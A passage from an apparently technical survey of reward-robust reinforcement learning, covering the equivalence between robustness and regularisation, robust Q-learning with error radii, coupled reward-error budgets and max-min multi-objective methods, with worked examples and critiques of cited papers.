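A network's fitting errors also build up from one update to the next. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) presents a method for uncertain transitions that uses a soft maximum with a fixed reference distribution, and extends the method's convergence argument to inexact updates. By this kind of argument, if every update misses its target by at most η, the Q-values can end up wrong by as much as η/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per update could grow to 1. The designer usually can't measure η, because it is the largest error over all states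 and actions, including those missing from the data.

The designer can avoid most of these problems by running the finished policy many times under the nominal reward, subtracting (1/β) · log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) from the reward at each step, and averaging the discounted totals. With π0 and β fixed in advance, this estimates the policy's worst-case return over the set above, whether the policy is greedy, noisy or badly trained. The method requires a simulator or enough real runs, and it has the same limits as the set, such as poor coverage of a single overrated reward.

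### Recent uses of the robust reading

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the equivalence between its entropy-based uncertainty set and regularised training well known. It uses PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, and adds the regularisation term to the reward.

The paper examines an adversary that may waste updates on potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Shaping shifts every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. The paper measures what share of the adversary's updates is shaping and learns a Φ to remove that part of the reward. The worst-case reward for a KL penalty, V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)], is entirely shaping with Φ = −V, so all policies have the same return under it.

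*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses the entropy version. It builds on soft actor-critic and trains its Q-function on a squared soft Bellman error with data from a replay memory. Its state values include an entropy bonus and have no reference policy, so they cannot serve directly as guaranteed returns.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead studies a bonus that rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states. It proves that this regulariser also solves a reward-robust problem exactly, and it examines disturbances confined to one region of the state space. The soft maximum alone cannot implement the regulariser, because the bonus depends on how often the policy visits each state, and penalties on visit frequencies require a different formula.

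### Husain and colleagues' Theorem 4

Let TQ be the ordinary Bellman backup under the nominal reward:

TQ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The difference TQ − Q is the Bellman error. For a convex penalty Ω on the occupancy measure and a starting distribution p0, Theorem 4 states, in the notation used so far, that

max over μ of [ Σ μ(s,a) · r(s,a) − (1/β) · Ω(μ) ]

equals

min over Q of [ (1/β) · Ω\*( β·(TQ − Q) ) + Σ p0(s) · max over a of Q(s,a) ]

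The first term in the minimisation penalises Bellman error, and the second is the value of the starting state. The formula follows from the game in which the adversary chooses a reward r′ and pays for the change. Every Q is the optimal Q-function for exactly one reward function:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Conversely, each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, because the Bellman backup is a contraction. The adversary can therefore choose Q instead of r′. The best return under r_Q is the starting value of Q, and the adversary lowers each reward by r − r_Q = TQ − Q, which is the Bellman error.

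For the squared-error case, take Ω(μ) = Σ μ(s,a)². The conjugate maximises μx − μ² for each state-action pair. The best μ is x/2, which gives x²/4. Inserting x = β·(TQ − Q) and dividing by β gives

min over Q of [ (β/4) · Σ (TQ(s,a) − Q(s,a))² + Σ p0(s) · max over a of Q(s,a) ]

The sum of squares resembles the deep Q-learning loss. Husain and colleagues concluded that training with this loss is related to regularising the policy.

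Their theorem requires Ω\* to be increasing, meaning that a larger reward reduction never carries a smaller penalty for the adversary. The square violates this condition, since x²/4 falls as x rises from −2 to 0. Husain and colleagues remark that minimising over Q then gives only an upper bound on the regularised objective. This does not guarantee a return, because a guarantee would need a lower bound.

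One repair is to restrict the conjugate's maximisation to μ ≥ 0, since visit frequencies cannot be negative. The square then becomes max(x, 0)²/4, which is increasing, so the theorem applies with full equality. The resulting loss penalises Q-values below their backup but not those above it.

Equality also holds for the full square, because Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one. At the minimum, the Bellman error is 2μ(s,a)/β, where μ is the occupancy measure of the regularised policy. This is never negative, so the full-square and positive-part versions have the same minimum value. The positive-part version is easier to minimise because it is convex in Q, which the full square need not be.

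In the single decision with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and β = 1, the best policy plays action one with probability 0.575. The adversary lowers the rewards by 1.15 and 0.85, twice the action probabilities, so both Q-values become −0.05. Adding the penalty term of 0.511 gives a total of 0.461. The policy's objective has the same value, an expected reward of 0.9725 minus a penalty of 0.511.

The two Q-values are equal, so acting greedily on them does not identify the better action. The designer would have to recover the policy from the Bellman errors, using π(a) = β·(r(a) − Q(a))/2.

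### The missing discount factor

As printed, Husain and colleagues' Theorem 4 mistakenly omits a factor of 1 − γ from the starting value. They scale the visit frequencies to sum to 1, which multiplies every return by 1 − γ, so the starting value needs the same factor. Their Theorem 3 includes it, as does Brekelmans and colleagues' version of the minimisation, which uses state values instead of Q-values.

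A problem with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The scaled frequency is 1, so the regularised objective is 1 − 1² = 0. The printed formula requires minimising

¼ · (1 − 0.1·Q)² + Q

which gives −90 at Q = −190. With 0.1·Q as the last term, the minimum is 0 at Q = −10, as it should be. The value −90 is correct for the unscaled frequency of 10, since 10 − 10² = −90. The version of the theorem above uses unscaled frequencies and therefore needs no extra factor.

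### Does the theorem explain ordinary deep Q-learning?

Standard training omits the starting-value term and minimises only the squared error. If the Q-function can fit every target, the minimum is zero and Q equals TQ everywhere. Q is then the ordinary optimal Q-function for the nominal reward, so the adversary has no effect. In the example, the Q-values return to 1.1 and 0.8, and the agent always plays action one. The starting-value term creates the robustness by pushing the Q-values down, while the squared error limits how far they fall.

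Adding the missing term to a standard DQN would not be enough, because the target network is frozen. When Q can change on both sides of the Bellman error, lowering a later Q-value also lowers the targets of earlier moves. This carries the adversary's reductions forward, and the error at each state-action pair becomes 2μ(s,a)/β. With frozen targets, the derivative of the starting value affects only the states where runs begin. In the corridor, training would account for reward errors in the top square and ignore the bottom square, where the exit is.

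Using the same network on both sides creates another problem when transitions are random. Suppose the next state's value is 0 or 2 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9 and zero reward, the sampled target is 0 or 1.8, so even the correct Q-value of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.81. With a frozen target, this error is a constant that does not affect the fit. If the learner can also change the target, it can reduce the loss by making the values of the possible next states more alike, even when their true values differ.

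The replay memory also affects which penalty the squared error represents. For a loss averaged over a buffer with frequencies ν(s,a), Husain and colleagues derived the penalty ¼ · Σ μ(s,a)²/ν(s,a), which is large where the policy often visits pairs that are rare in the buffer. In the single decision at β = 1, the policy plays action one with probability 0.954 if 90% of the buffer's data are on that action, but with probability 0.154 if only 10% are, although the rewards are the same.

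This caution may suit a designer with a fixed dataset who trusts the reward less where data are scarce. In ordinary deep Q-learning, the agent keeps adding its own behaviour to the replay buffer, so the penalty and the corresponding set of rewards change throughout training.

By the theorem's construction, the greedy policy of a DQN that has not fitted its targets exactly is optimal for the reward r − (TQ − Q), the nominal reward minus the Bellman error. The fitting process produced this reward, and it need not be bad for the policy. If the errors are negative, it is higher than the nominal reward. A small Bellman error therefore means that the policy is optimal for a reward close to the nominal one, but the designer cannot infer from it how much reward the policy would get if the nominal reward were wrong.

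## Robust Q-learning with a stated error radius

In the entropy-regularised methods, β and the reference policy determine the robust set. A designer with evidence about the reward would rather first state how wrong each reward might be, then train a policy against the resulting set. Derman and colleagues showed that regularised training can also do this, and they built Q-learning algorithms on the result. For reward errors the algorithm is very simple, and the main difficulty is choosing the error radius.

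### Why rectangular sets allow a Bellman backup

A Bellman backup against an adversary works only if the adversary's best choice in one state does not depend on its choices in other states. Suppose the adversary can lower the rewards of two states by a total of 1. To find the worst-case value of one state, we need to know how much the adversary lowers the reward of the other, which depends on how often the policy visits each state.

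In a rectangular set this problem does not arise. The set is a product of separate sets R(s), one for each state, so any choice in one state is compatible with any choice in another. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value then satisfies

V(s) = min over r in R(s) of Σ π(a|s) · r(s,a) + γ · Σ π(a|s) · E[V(s′)]

The minimum applies only to the first sum, because the transitions are known. Lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of an earlier one, so the adversary can choose the worst rewards in every state at once. The same reward function is then the worst case from every starting state, and some policy is best from every starting state. The minimum does not depend on V, so each round of backups still shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, as in an ordinary problem.

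If the adversary chooses the errors separately in each state, the errors of different actions in that state may still be linked, as they are when the error set is a ball. If it chooses separately for each state-action pair, each error varies within its own interval, independently of the others. As in the single decision, a random policy can be better than every deterministic one only when the errors are linked.

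### From an uncertainty set to a penalty

Write each possible reward function as r + e, where r is the nominal reward and e is the error, and let E(s) be the set of errors that the designer allows in state s. The support function of this set is

σₛ(y) = max over e in E(s) of Σ e(a) · y(a)

At y = −π, it gives the largest drop in expected reward that the adversary can cause in state s. Theorem 1 of Derman and colleagues says that the worst-case value function of a policy is the largest function V that satisfies, in every state,

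V(s) ≤ Σ π(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ) − σₛ(−π)

Without the last term, this expression would be the policy's ordinary value under the nominal reward. A reward-robust problem is therefore a regularised problem whose penalty is the support function of the uncertainty set.

The proof starts from the constraint that V(s) is at most the one-step backup under every allowed reward function. Only the tightest bound matters, and because the set is rectangular, the tightest bound in state s depends only on the errors in s. This bound is the nominal backup minus the largest drop those errors can cause. The published proof uses a general duality theorem for this step, but for rewards the definition of the support function is enough.

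The penalty has a simple form for the sets that designers are most likely to use:

| Errors allowed in a state | Penalty in that state |
|---|---|
| each error at most w(a) in size | Σ π(a) · w(a) |
| error vector of length at most ρ | ρ‖π‖ |
| absolute errors adding up to at most ρ | ρ · (highest action probability) |
| a finite list of error vectors | largest expected drop over the list |

The penalty for the ball is the same as in the single-decision case, but it applies in every state, and the radius may differ between states. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) first published the theorem in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, and the 2023 version added the learning algorithms.

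The theorem also helps methods that adjust the policy directly. In an ordinary policy gradient, the agent makes an action more likely in proportion to its Q-value. For the ball, Derman and colleagues proved that the agent only needs to replace Q(s,a) with

Q(s,a) − ρ · π(a|s)/‖π‖

where Q now includes the penalties in later states. The extra term discourages the agent from relying on one action. All the data can come from the nominal environment, so nobody has to simulate the worst-case reward.

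### Subtracting the radius from each reward

With independent intervals, the worst case is again the lower end of every interval. The robust problem is then an ordinary MDP with the reward r(s,a) − w(s,a), and ordinary Q-learning solves it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [ r − w(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Any other reinforcement learning algorithm would also work, since only the reward has changed. The Q-table converges under the usual conditions, however large the radii are.

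Using the same error radius everywhere does not change the learned policy if the task never ends. With a radius of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, every policy loses 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 from every state. All Q-values fall by 10, so their order stays the same and the agent behaves exactly as it did before. The lower Q-values are valid guarantees, but the training has not made the policy any more robust, because the nominal policy was already the best worst-case policy for this uncertainty set.

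If the task can end early, the same subtraction changes the policy, often for the worse, because it penalizes the agent for continuing. An agent that stops after 10 steps loses about 0.96 in total, while one that continues for 100 steps loses about 6.3.

In the three-square corridor, the agent starts at the top, with γ = 0.9 and an error radius of 0.5 on every move. Walking down guarantees a return of 0.81 − 0.5 × 2.71 ≈ −0.55. Leaving through the upper exit guarantees −0.50, so the agent gives up the task. It does this whenever the radius exceeds about 0.47.

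Giving up is correct for this set, in which every move might carry a penalty of 0.5. But if the designer doubts only the reward at the lower exit, the radius can be 0.5 there and zero elsewhere. Walking down then guarantees 0.405 and leaving at the top guarantees 0, so the agent walks down.

The subtraction also assumes that nothing uncertain happens after the run ends. If the designer is equally unsure about the reward after that point, the agent should keep losing 0.5 per step. Leaving at the top is then worth −5 and walking down is worth −4.19, so the agent walks down again.

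If the ball instead has the same radius in every state, the agent mixes actions wherever the best two Q-values differ by less than ρ, as in the single decision, even if the task never ends. The Q-learning target becomes r + γ·x(s′), where x(s′) is the best guarantee for the ball, computed with Q-values in place of rewards. x changes by no more than the largest change in any Q-value, so the backup still converges. However, even a uniform mixture of k actions loses ρ/√k per step, so a large radius can still make the agent stop early.

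### Where different radii could come from

For intervals, the radius has to vary with what the designer knows, such as the number of observations. The half-width that Xiao and colleagues derived for a single decision also works for a table, with k set to the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states, four actions and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a half-width of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 1,800 observations of every pair.

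Counting observations has two weaknesses. An agent that avoids rarely tried actions never collects the data that would narrow their intervals, so it should explore by a separate rule, which Q-learning allows. More seriously, counts reflect uncertainty from noise but not from mistakes in the reward function. If the designer specified the wrong reward for a collision, the interval will shrink around that wrong value as the agent repeatedly observes it.

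Disagreement between people who judge the reward can sometimes reveal such a mistake. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines it with disagreement between five Q-functions that start from different random values. Let Q̄(s,a) be their average and σ_Q(s,a) their standard deviation, and let σ_h(s,a) be the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators assign. With the settings used in the main experiments, the agent usually picks the action with the highest score

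Q̄(s,a) / (1 + σ_Q(s,a) + σ_h(s,a))

The correction varies between states and actions, so it avoids the problem with a uniform radius. But because it divides the average instead of subtracting from it, uncertainty makes actions with negative values look better. For example, an action with an average of −10 and a total disagreement of 1 gets a score of −5, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to be worth −6. Singha's proof that scores fall as uncertainty grows covers only positive values.

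Division also can't turn a positive value into a negative one. This limits the method in the case it is meant for, where a state looks rewarding but is harmful. Singha rejects subtraction because it can produce negative rewards and abrupt changes, but a worst-case reward sometimes has to be negative.

The convergence proof covers a different algorithm, which applies a weight to each reward but not to the value of the next state. It also keeps the weights fixed while the Q-values change, although σ_Q comes from those Q-values.

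In the main experiment, an agent moves through a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and −0.1 for each ordinary step. Three trap squares give a reward of 4 in training, although the true objective penalises them. Over the last 100 training episodes, the agent trained with the robust method visited traps 274 times on average, compared with 4,289.5 for DQN, a reduction of 93.6%. Three other baselines, all more cautious, did no better than DQN.

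These numbers do not show that the agent learned the task. The method's average training reward was 1.23 per episode, which is what an agent gets from 2.74 trap visits at 4 each, 97.26 other moves at −0.1, and no goal reward. The same calculation, with each method's own trap visits, gives DQN's average of 165.87 and the averages of the other three baselines. It implies episodes of 100 moves, although the paper gives a limit of 80. Apparently none of the agents reached the goal, and the new method mostly learned to move around without touching the traps.

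Results from a 6 × 6 grid are harder to interpret. The method's true return was −4.0, which equals 40 moves at −0.1 each and again suggests that the agent never reached the goal. But its observed return was 9.1, which fits an agent that walks straight to the goal. The reported gap between the two returns is 3.2, although the figures differ by 13.1.

The simulated annotators also made the problem easier. According to the paper's appendix, one annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed most at the squares where the reward was wrong. Without the annotators, trap visits on the small grid rose from about 0 to 4, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning. If all the annotators had made the same mistake about the traps, they would have disagreed little there, and the method would have had little reason to avoid the traps.

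### R² Q-learning

Derman and colleagues designed R² Q-learning for errors in both the rewards and the transitions. The name stands for "twice regularised", because the penalty depends on the policy and on the value function. The designer supplies a reward radius w(s,a) and a transition radius τ(s,a) for every pair. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. In state s, take the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
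2. For every state x in the table, set v(x) to the highest Q-value in x, and compute the length ‖v‖ = √(Σ v(x)²).
3. Compute the error D = r − w(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − γ · τ(s,a) · ‖v‖ − Q(s,a).
4. Add η · D to Q(s,a).

The reward penalty in step 3 is the subtraction described above. If the designer knows the transitions and is unsure only about the reward, τ is zero, step 2 is unnecessary, and R² Q-learning adds nothing beyond this subtraction.

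The other penalty covers errors of length at most τ in the vector of transition probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an error lowers the expected next value by at most τ‖v‖. This penalty is more pessimistic than necessary, because the changed vector need not be a probability distribution. Suppose 100 states all have a value of 10. Changing the transition probabilities could not lower the expected next value, since every next state has the same value. But ‖v‖ is 100, so at γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01 the algorithm subtracts 0.99 at every step. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this constraint, and point to work by Kumar and co-authors that includes it.

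The greedy step can stay the same as in ordinary Q-learning, because both penalties apply to each action separately, so mixing actions has no benefit. For a ball that links the actions of a state, the paper gives only a planning algorithm, which requires known transitions. Its greedy step finds the best mixture of actions in each state by projecting onto the set of probability distributions.

When the reward radius w and the transition radius τ are the same for every state-action pair, the transition penalty is also the same for every pair, because the length ‖v‖ is a single number for the whole table. The algorithm therefore subtracts w + γτ‖v‖ for every pair. In a task that never ends, R² Q-learning then converges to Q-values in the same order as the nominal ones, so its policy protects against reward and transition errors no better than ordinary Q-learning does.

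### When R² Q-learning converges

The convergence theorem makes the usual assumptions of tabular Q-learning about exploration and learning rates, and it places no limit on the reward radius. For the transition radius with n states, the backup is a contraction if

τ < (1 − γ)/(γ√n)

For 100 states, this allows a radius of up to 0.011 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

A further condition ensures that raising the value of a next state never lowers the value of the current one. Derman and colleagues state it as a minimum over pairs of non-negative vectors of length 1 and write that its interpretation is unclear. The minimum is the smallest transition probability in the model, because each vector can put all its weight on a single entry. In a grid where the agent can only move to neighbouring squares, that probability is zero, so the condition rules out any positive τ. Without the condition,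 the Q-values still converge, but the proof that the greedy policy is optimal no longer applies.

### Computing time

The main practical result is speed. Derman and colleagues compared ordinary, regularised and robust versions of the same algorithms, where the robust version solves the adversary's problem numerically at every update. On a 5 × 5 maze, the regularised and robust versions agreed on the value of a policy that moves at random, as the theory predicts.

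| Calculation | Ordinary | R² | Robust with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a policy, 5 × 5 maze | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy, same maze | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |
| One tabular Q-learning update, 10 × 10 grid | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One network update, Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

The 2,740-to-1 advantage in policy evaluation is relative to a general-purpose solver. The paper cites faster specialised methods for some sets of uncertain transitions, and reward intervals don't require a solver.

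### R² double DQN

A neural network has no table from which to compute ‖v‖, so Derman and colleagues estimate it from the states in each random batch B from the replay memory. They sum v(x)² over the batch, smooth this sum with a moving average over successive batches, and take the square root. Because they use a sum rather than an average, doubling the batch size makes the estimate about 1.4 times as large, so the effect of a given transition radius depends on the batch size.

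The target for a transition is

y = r − w + γ · Q(s′,a\*) − γ · τ · ‖v‖ estimated on B

where a\* is the next action that double DQN selects. In the printed formula, the target network selects this action and the main network evaluates it, the reverse of the original double DQN. The rest is ordinary training on the squared error, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

The deep Q-learning experiments used three standard control tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm up to a target height, and in Mountaincar, it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. In these two tasks, the reward is −1 per step until the agent succeeds. The baselines were double DQN and a robust double DQN with a solver. Each method trained with five random seeds, and the two robust methods used a radius of 0.0001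 for both rewards and transitions.

After training, the experimenters changed the physics, for example the mass of the pole or the strength of gravity. In other runs, they changed it abruptly at step 20. R² double DQN performed about as well as the version with a solver, and both usually performed better than double DQN, except when the mass of the pole changed, where all three did about equally well. In Mountaincar, R² double DQN performed much better than either baseline when gravity changed.

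None of these tests changed a reward. Neither did an earlier tabular test, in which a simulated Mars rover crosses a 10 × 10 grid with rocks. The experimenters instead raised the probability that the rover moves in a random direction, and the two robust methods were again less sensitive to this change than ordinary Q-learning. So the paper contains no evidence on how an R² agent performs when its reward is wrong.

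It is also unclear that the penalties caused the gains under changed physics. Both radii were uniform, so every target in a batch fell by the same amount. In all three control tasks, the return depends only on how long the episode lasts, so a constant penalty per step doesn't change the order of the policies. In Cartpole, this holds only if the penalty is below the reward of 1, and with γ = 0.99 and a batch of 64 states, it is at most about 0.08. R² double DQN and double DQN should therefore rank policies in the same order once fully trained. The rover was trained without random moves, so ordinary Q-learning already takes a shortest path, and a constant penalty per step gives no reason to choose a longer, safer one.

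The differences must then arise during training. Lower targets may have offset some of double DQN's remaining overestimation, or five seeds may have been too few. In Mountaincar, R² double DQN also beat double DQN under the original physics, where a robust method should have no advantage. This suggests that double DQN had not finished learning the task. Using radii that differ between states would test the method better.

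### What recent work on uncertain transitions adds

Newer robust Q-learning mostly deals with transitions. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* extends DQN to continuous states by letting the adversary shift the distribution of the next state. It measures the shift by the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the average distance that probability has to move, plus an entropy term that makes the calculation easier. For a transition from s to s′, let

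f(x) = r(s,a,x) + γ · max over b of Q(x,b)

be the reward plus the discounted value if the next state had been x. With a radius ε for the shift and a weight δ on the entropy term, the target is

max over λ > 0 of [ −λε − λδ · log E exp( −( f(x) + λ‖s′ − x‖ )/(λδ) ) ]

where x comes from a fixed distribution chosen by the designer. The adversary looks for states with a low f(x) and pays λ for each unit of distance from s′. To compute the target, the algorithm draws a number of candidate states and then finds the best λ with a few steps of Newton's method.

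The paper proves that exact backups of this kind converge at the usual rate of γ per round. The proof also applies to reward errors, because subtracting a fixed radius does not affect the contraction.

The target itself cannot be reused when the reward is uncertain. It requires the value of the reward function at every candidate state, including states the agent did not reach, and it does not use the reward the agent observed. The method therefore assumes that the reward function is correct and available for any state. Its radius is also a distance between states, so it cannot represent uncertainty about how bad a collision is.

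Another problem is that the algorithm picks the best λ separately for each observed next state, although the theory calls for one λ for the whole distribution of next states. The paper shows that this makes the targets too high on average, which is the wrong direction for a worst-case estimate. With reward errors, the agent subtracts a known radius directly, so using a single observed transition does not introduce this bias.

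Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. The usual proof of convergence relies on the discount factor γ, which this setting lacks. They prove that the robust backup still shrinks the differences between Q-values, provided that the environment mixes its states well enough and the uncertainty set is not too large. The number of samples their Q-learning algorithm needs to reach an accuracy of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². The algorithm updates every state-action pair in each round, so it requires a simulator that can start from any of them.

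Their reward function is known and fixed. If the reward had interval errors, we would again only need to subtract the radius, and the existing theory for ordinary average-reward problems would then apply. A uniform radius of 0.1 would lower every policy's average reward by 0.1 and leave the best policy unchanged.

Xu and colleagues note that rectangular sets make backups tractable but cannot represent correlations between errors in different state-action pairs. Such correlations are common in rewards, for instance when one badly calibrated sensor supplies the reward in every state. Using a separate interval for each pair then gives a lower guarantee than necessary.

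## Reward errors that are linked across states

A rectangular set lets the adversary give every reward its worst value at once, and the losses add up over a run. Suppose an agent follows a path that visits three states once each, with no discounting. If each reward may be wrong by up to α separately, the adversary lowers all three by α and the path loses 3α. If instead the errors share one Euclidean budget, so that √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²) is at most α, the adversary does best by lowering each reward by α/√3, and the path loses √3·α, or about 1.73α. On a path through 100 states, the loss is 100α with separate errors and 10α with a shared budget.

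### The penalty for a shared budget

For a general policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for the ball in a single decision carries over, with visit frequencies in place of action probabilities. The adversary's best choice of errors is e = −αμ/‖μ‖, and the worst-case return is

J(π, r) − α‖μ‖

The adversary lowers the reward most at the state-action pairs that the policy visits most. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, along with versions for other measures of total error.

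| Errors allowed | Loss of return |
|---|---|
| each error at most α | α · Σ μ(s,a) |
| length of the error vector at most α in each state | α · Σ μ(s) · ‖π(·\|s)‖ |
| length of the whole error vector at most α | α‖μ‖ |
| absolute errors adding up to at most α | α · (highest μ(s,a)) |

If the designer knows some rewards more accurately than others, the budget can instead limit √(Σ w(s,a)·e(s,a)²), with a large weight w on the rewards known more accurately. The loss is then α·√(Σ μ(s,a)²/w(s,a)).

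Sharing the error budget across moves can change which policy is best. With a separate error of 0.5 on every move, the best policy in the three-square corridor was to leave by the upper exit. If all the moves share a budget of 0.5, the best policy is to always walk down. Its frequencies are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which form a vector of length 1.57, so it guarantees 0.81 − 0.5 × 1.57, or about 0.02. Leaving at the top guarantees −0.5.

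Comparing the two sets at the same α, however, makes the shared budget look better than it is, because the same data would give the two sets different values of α. Suppose there are 400 pairs whose rewards have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. For a 95% guarantee, separate intervals need a half-width of about 3.7σ, while a ball that covers all the errors needs a radius of about 21σ. The worst-case total reward of a path through k different pairs then falls by 3.7kσ with intervals and by 21√k·σ with the ball. The ball gives the better guarantee only if the path visits at least 34 pairs, because on a shorter path the adversary can concentrate an error budget sized for all 400 pairs on a few rewards.

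### Why a Bellman backup cannot use this penalty

The length ‖μ‖ is a square root over the whole run, so the cost of one more step depends on the steps before it. Let α = 1, and suppose that in some state the agent can stop, which certainly pays 0, or take one more step with a nominal reward of 0.35. If the agent has already passed through n other pairs and continues with probability p, this choice contributes

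0.35·p − √(n + p²)

The best p is 0 with no earlier steps, 0.37 after one, 0.53 after two, and 1 after eight or more. The state, the actions and the nominal rewards are the same in every case, and a Q-value Q(s,a) does not take the number of earlier steps as an input.

A designer could still use the robust backup from the rectangular case, which takes the worst reward in each state separately. Gadot and colleagues proved that this backup converges to the solution for the smallest rectangular set containing the coupled set. That rectangular set allows the full budget of α in every state, so the path through three states again loses 3α.

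If the policy is fixed, one can compute μ first, subtract αμ(s,a)/‖μ‖ from each reward, and evaluate the policy with ordinary backups. But when the agent improves its policy by acting greedily, μ changes, which also changes the reward reductions used to compute the Q-values.

### Frequency regularisation

Gadot and colleagues therefore adjust the policy in small steps by policy gradient. The gradient of the worst-case return is the ordinary policy gradient, with Q-values computed for the current worst-case reward. The worst-case reward also changes with the policy, but for a small step this change has no first-order effect on the return, because the current worst-case reward already minimises the return.

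In the tabular case, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, getting within ε of the best worst-case return takes at most on the order of 1/ε updates, the same rate as without an adversary. Gadot and colleagues prove this for the Euclidean budget but not for a budget on the sum of absolute errors, where the worst-case return can have kinks. For uncertain transitions, they cite a bound that grows as 1/ε⁴.

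For large problems they train three networks, one each for the policy, the Q-function and the visit frequencies. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of transitions.
2. Adjust the policy towards actions with high Q-values.
3. Train the Q-function on the observed rewards minus αμ(s,a)/‖μ‖.
4. Train the frequency network.

The last step as printed seems to contain a mistake. The frequency of a state equals its starting probability plus γ times the flow from the states that lead to it, but the printed update uses the state that comes after it. For an agent that always walks down the corridor, this would give frequencies of 1, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the adversary would ignore the exit reward.

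Unlike the R² Q-learning experiments, these experiments changed the reward. In a small problem with known transitions, Gadot and colleagues drew 1,000 test rewards from a normal distribution with correlated errors and averaged the worst 5% of returns. The coupled method did better than one with a separate ball of the same radius in each state, and was less sensitive to the choice of α.

Gadot and colleagues also tested the coupled method on a continuous version of Mountaincar and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each task had a penalty zone whose size differed between training and testing. The baselines were PPO and domain randomisation, which trains on many altered rewards. Over ten seeds, the coupled method beat both when the zone's size differed greatly from training. It also beat plain PPO under the unchanged reward, where robustness should bring no benefit. Gadot and colleagues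 point out that regularisation can also improve average performance, so some of the advantage may come from better training.

### A finite list of reward functions

A list of complete candidate reward functions is also a coupled set. Suppose one expert thinks that only state A has a reward of −1, and another thinks that only state B does. A path through both has a total reward of −1 whichever expert is right, but its worst-case total under a rectangular set would be −2. For a single decision, a linear program found the best policy for such a list. A linear program also works for a sequence of decisions if the designer knows the transitions, with visit frequencies as the variables.

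Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem without known transitions. They wanted to treat several goals fairly, such as the waiting times on different roads, but maximising the lowest of K returns is the same problem whether the K rewards are goals or candidates. Their method works from the adversary's side:

max over π, min over k, of J(π, r_k) = min over w of J\*( Σ w_k·r_k )

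The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1, and J\* is the best return under the weighted reward. Finding J\* for a fixed w is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Because J\* is a convex function of w, the adversary can search for the minimizing weights by repeatedly adjusting w to lower J\*.

As with the coin flip, the right weights alone do not give the right policy. In a one-state example, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under two candidates. With the best weights, ½ each, the first two actions tie at 1.5. Park and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which turns the policy into a softmax and breaks the tie evenly. At β = 1, the policy plays each of the two actions with probability 0.384, and its reward is 1.38 per step under either candidate. At β = 10, the probabilities are 0.498 and the reward is 1.498, close to the maximum of 1.5.

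The agent stores all K rewards of every transition, so it can reuse old data when the weights change. Training alternates between two tasks:

1. Run soft Q-learning on the reward Σ w_k·r_k with the current weights.
2. Make about 20 copies of the Q-network, give each copy slightly different weights, and train it briefly. Fit a straight line to the copies' soft values in the starting states, and move w downhill along its slope.

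In theory, the slope in the direction of w_k is the current policy's return under candidate k, so the adversary shifts weight towards the candidates under which the agent does badly. Park and colleagues proved that, if the copies' values are exact, the fitted slope approaches the slope of a smoothed version of the objective as the number of copies grows. In their implementation, however, each copy gets only one gradient step and shares its targets with the others. The slope is therefore a rough estimate, because the copies differ only as a result of the immediate rewards in one batch.

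In the first test, an agent collects objects in a maze of four rooms, with one object of the first type and three of the second. The proposed method collected an average of 0.96 objects of the first type and 2.88 of the second. DQN trained on the average of the two rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56. A version of DQN that takes the minimum over the goals inside its target collected only 0.64 and 0.60, because it learns nothing until it has found both types. The goals don't conflict in this test, since one policy can collect everything and is best for any positive weights, so the advantage over ordinary DQN must come from better learning.

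A simulated traffic light was a better test. More cars came from the north and south than from the east and west, and each direction's reward was minus its waiting time. The lowest return among the four directions was −1,455 for the new method, −1,837 for the DQN with the minimum and −2,397 for the DQN with the average. The new method learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When Park and colleagues froze the weights at 0.25 each, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened.

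### Alternating best responses

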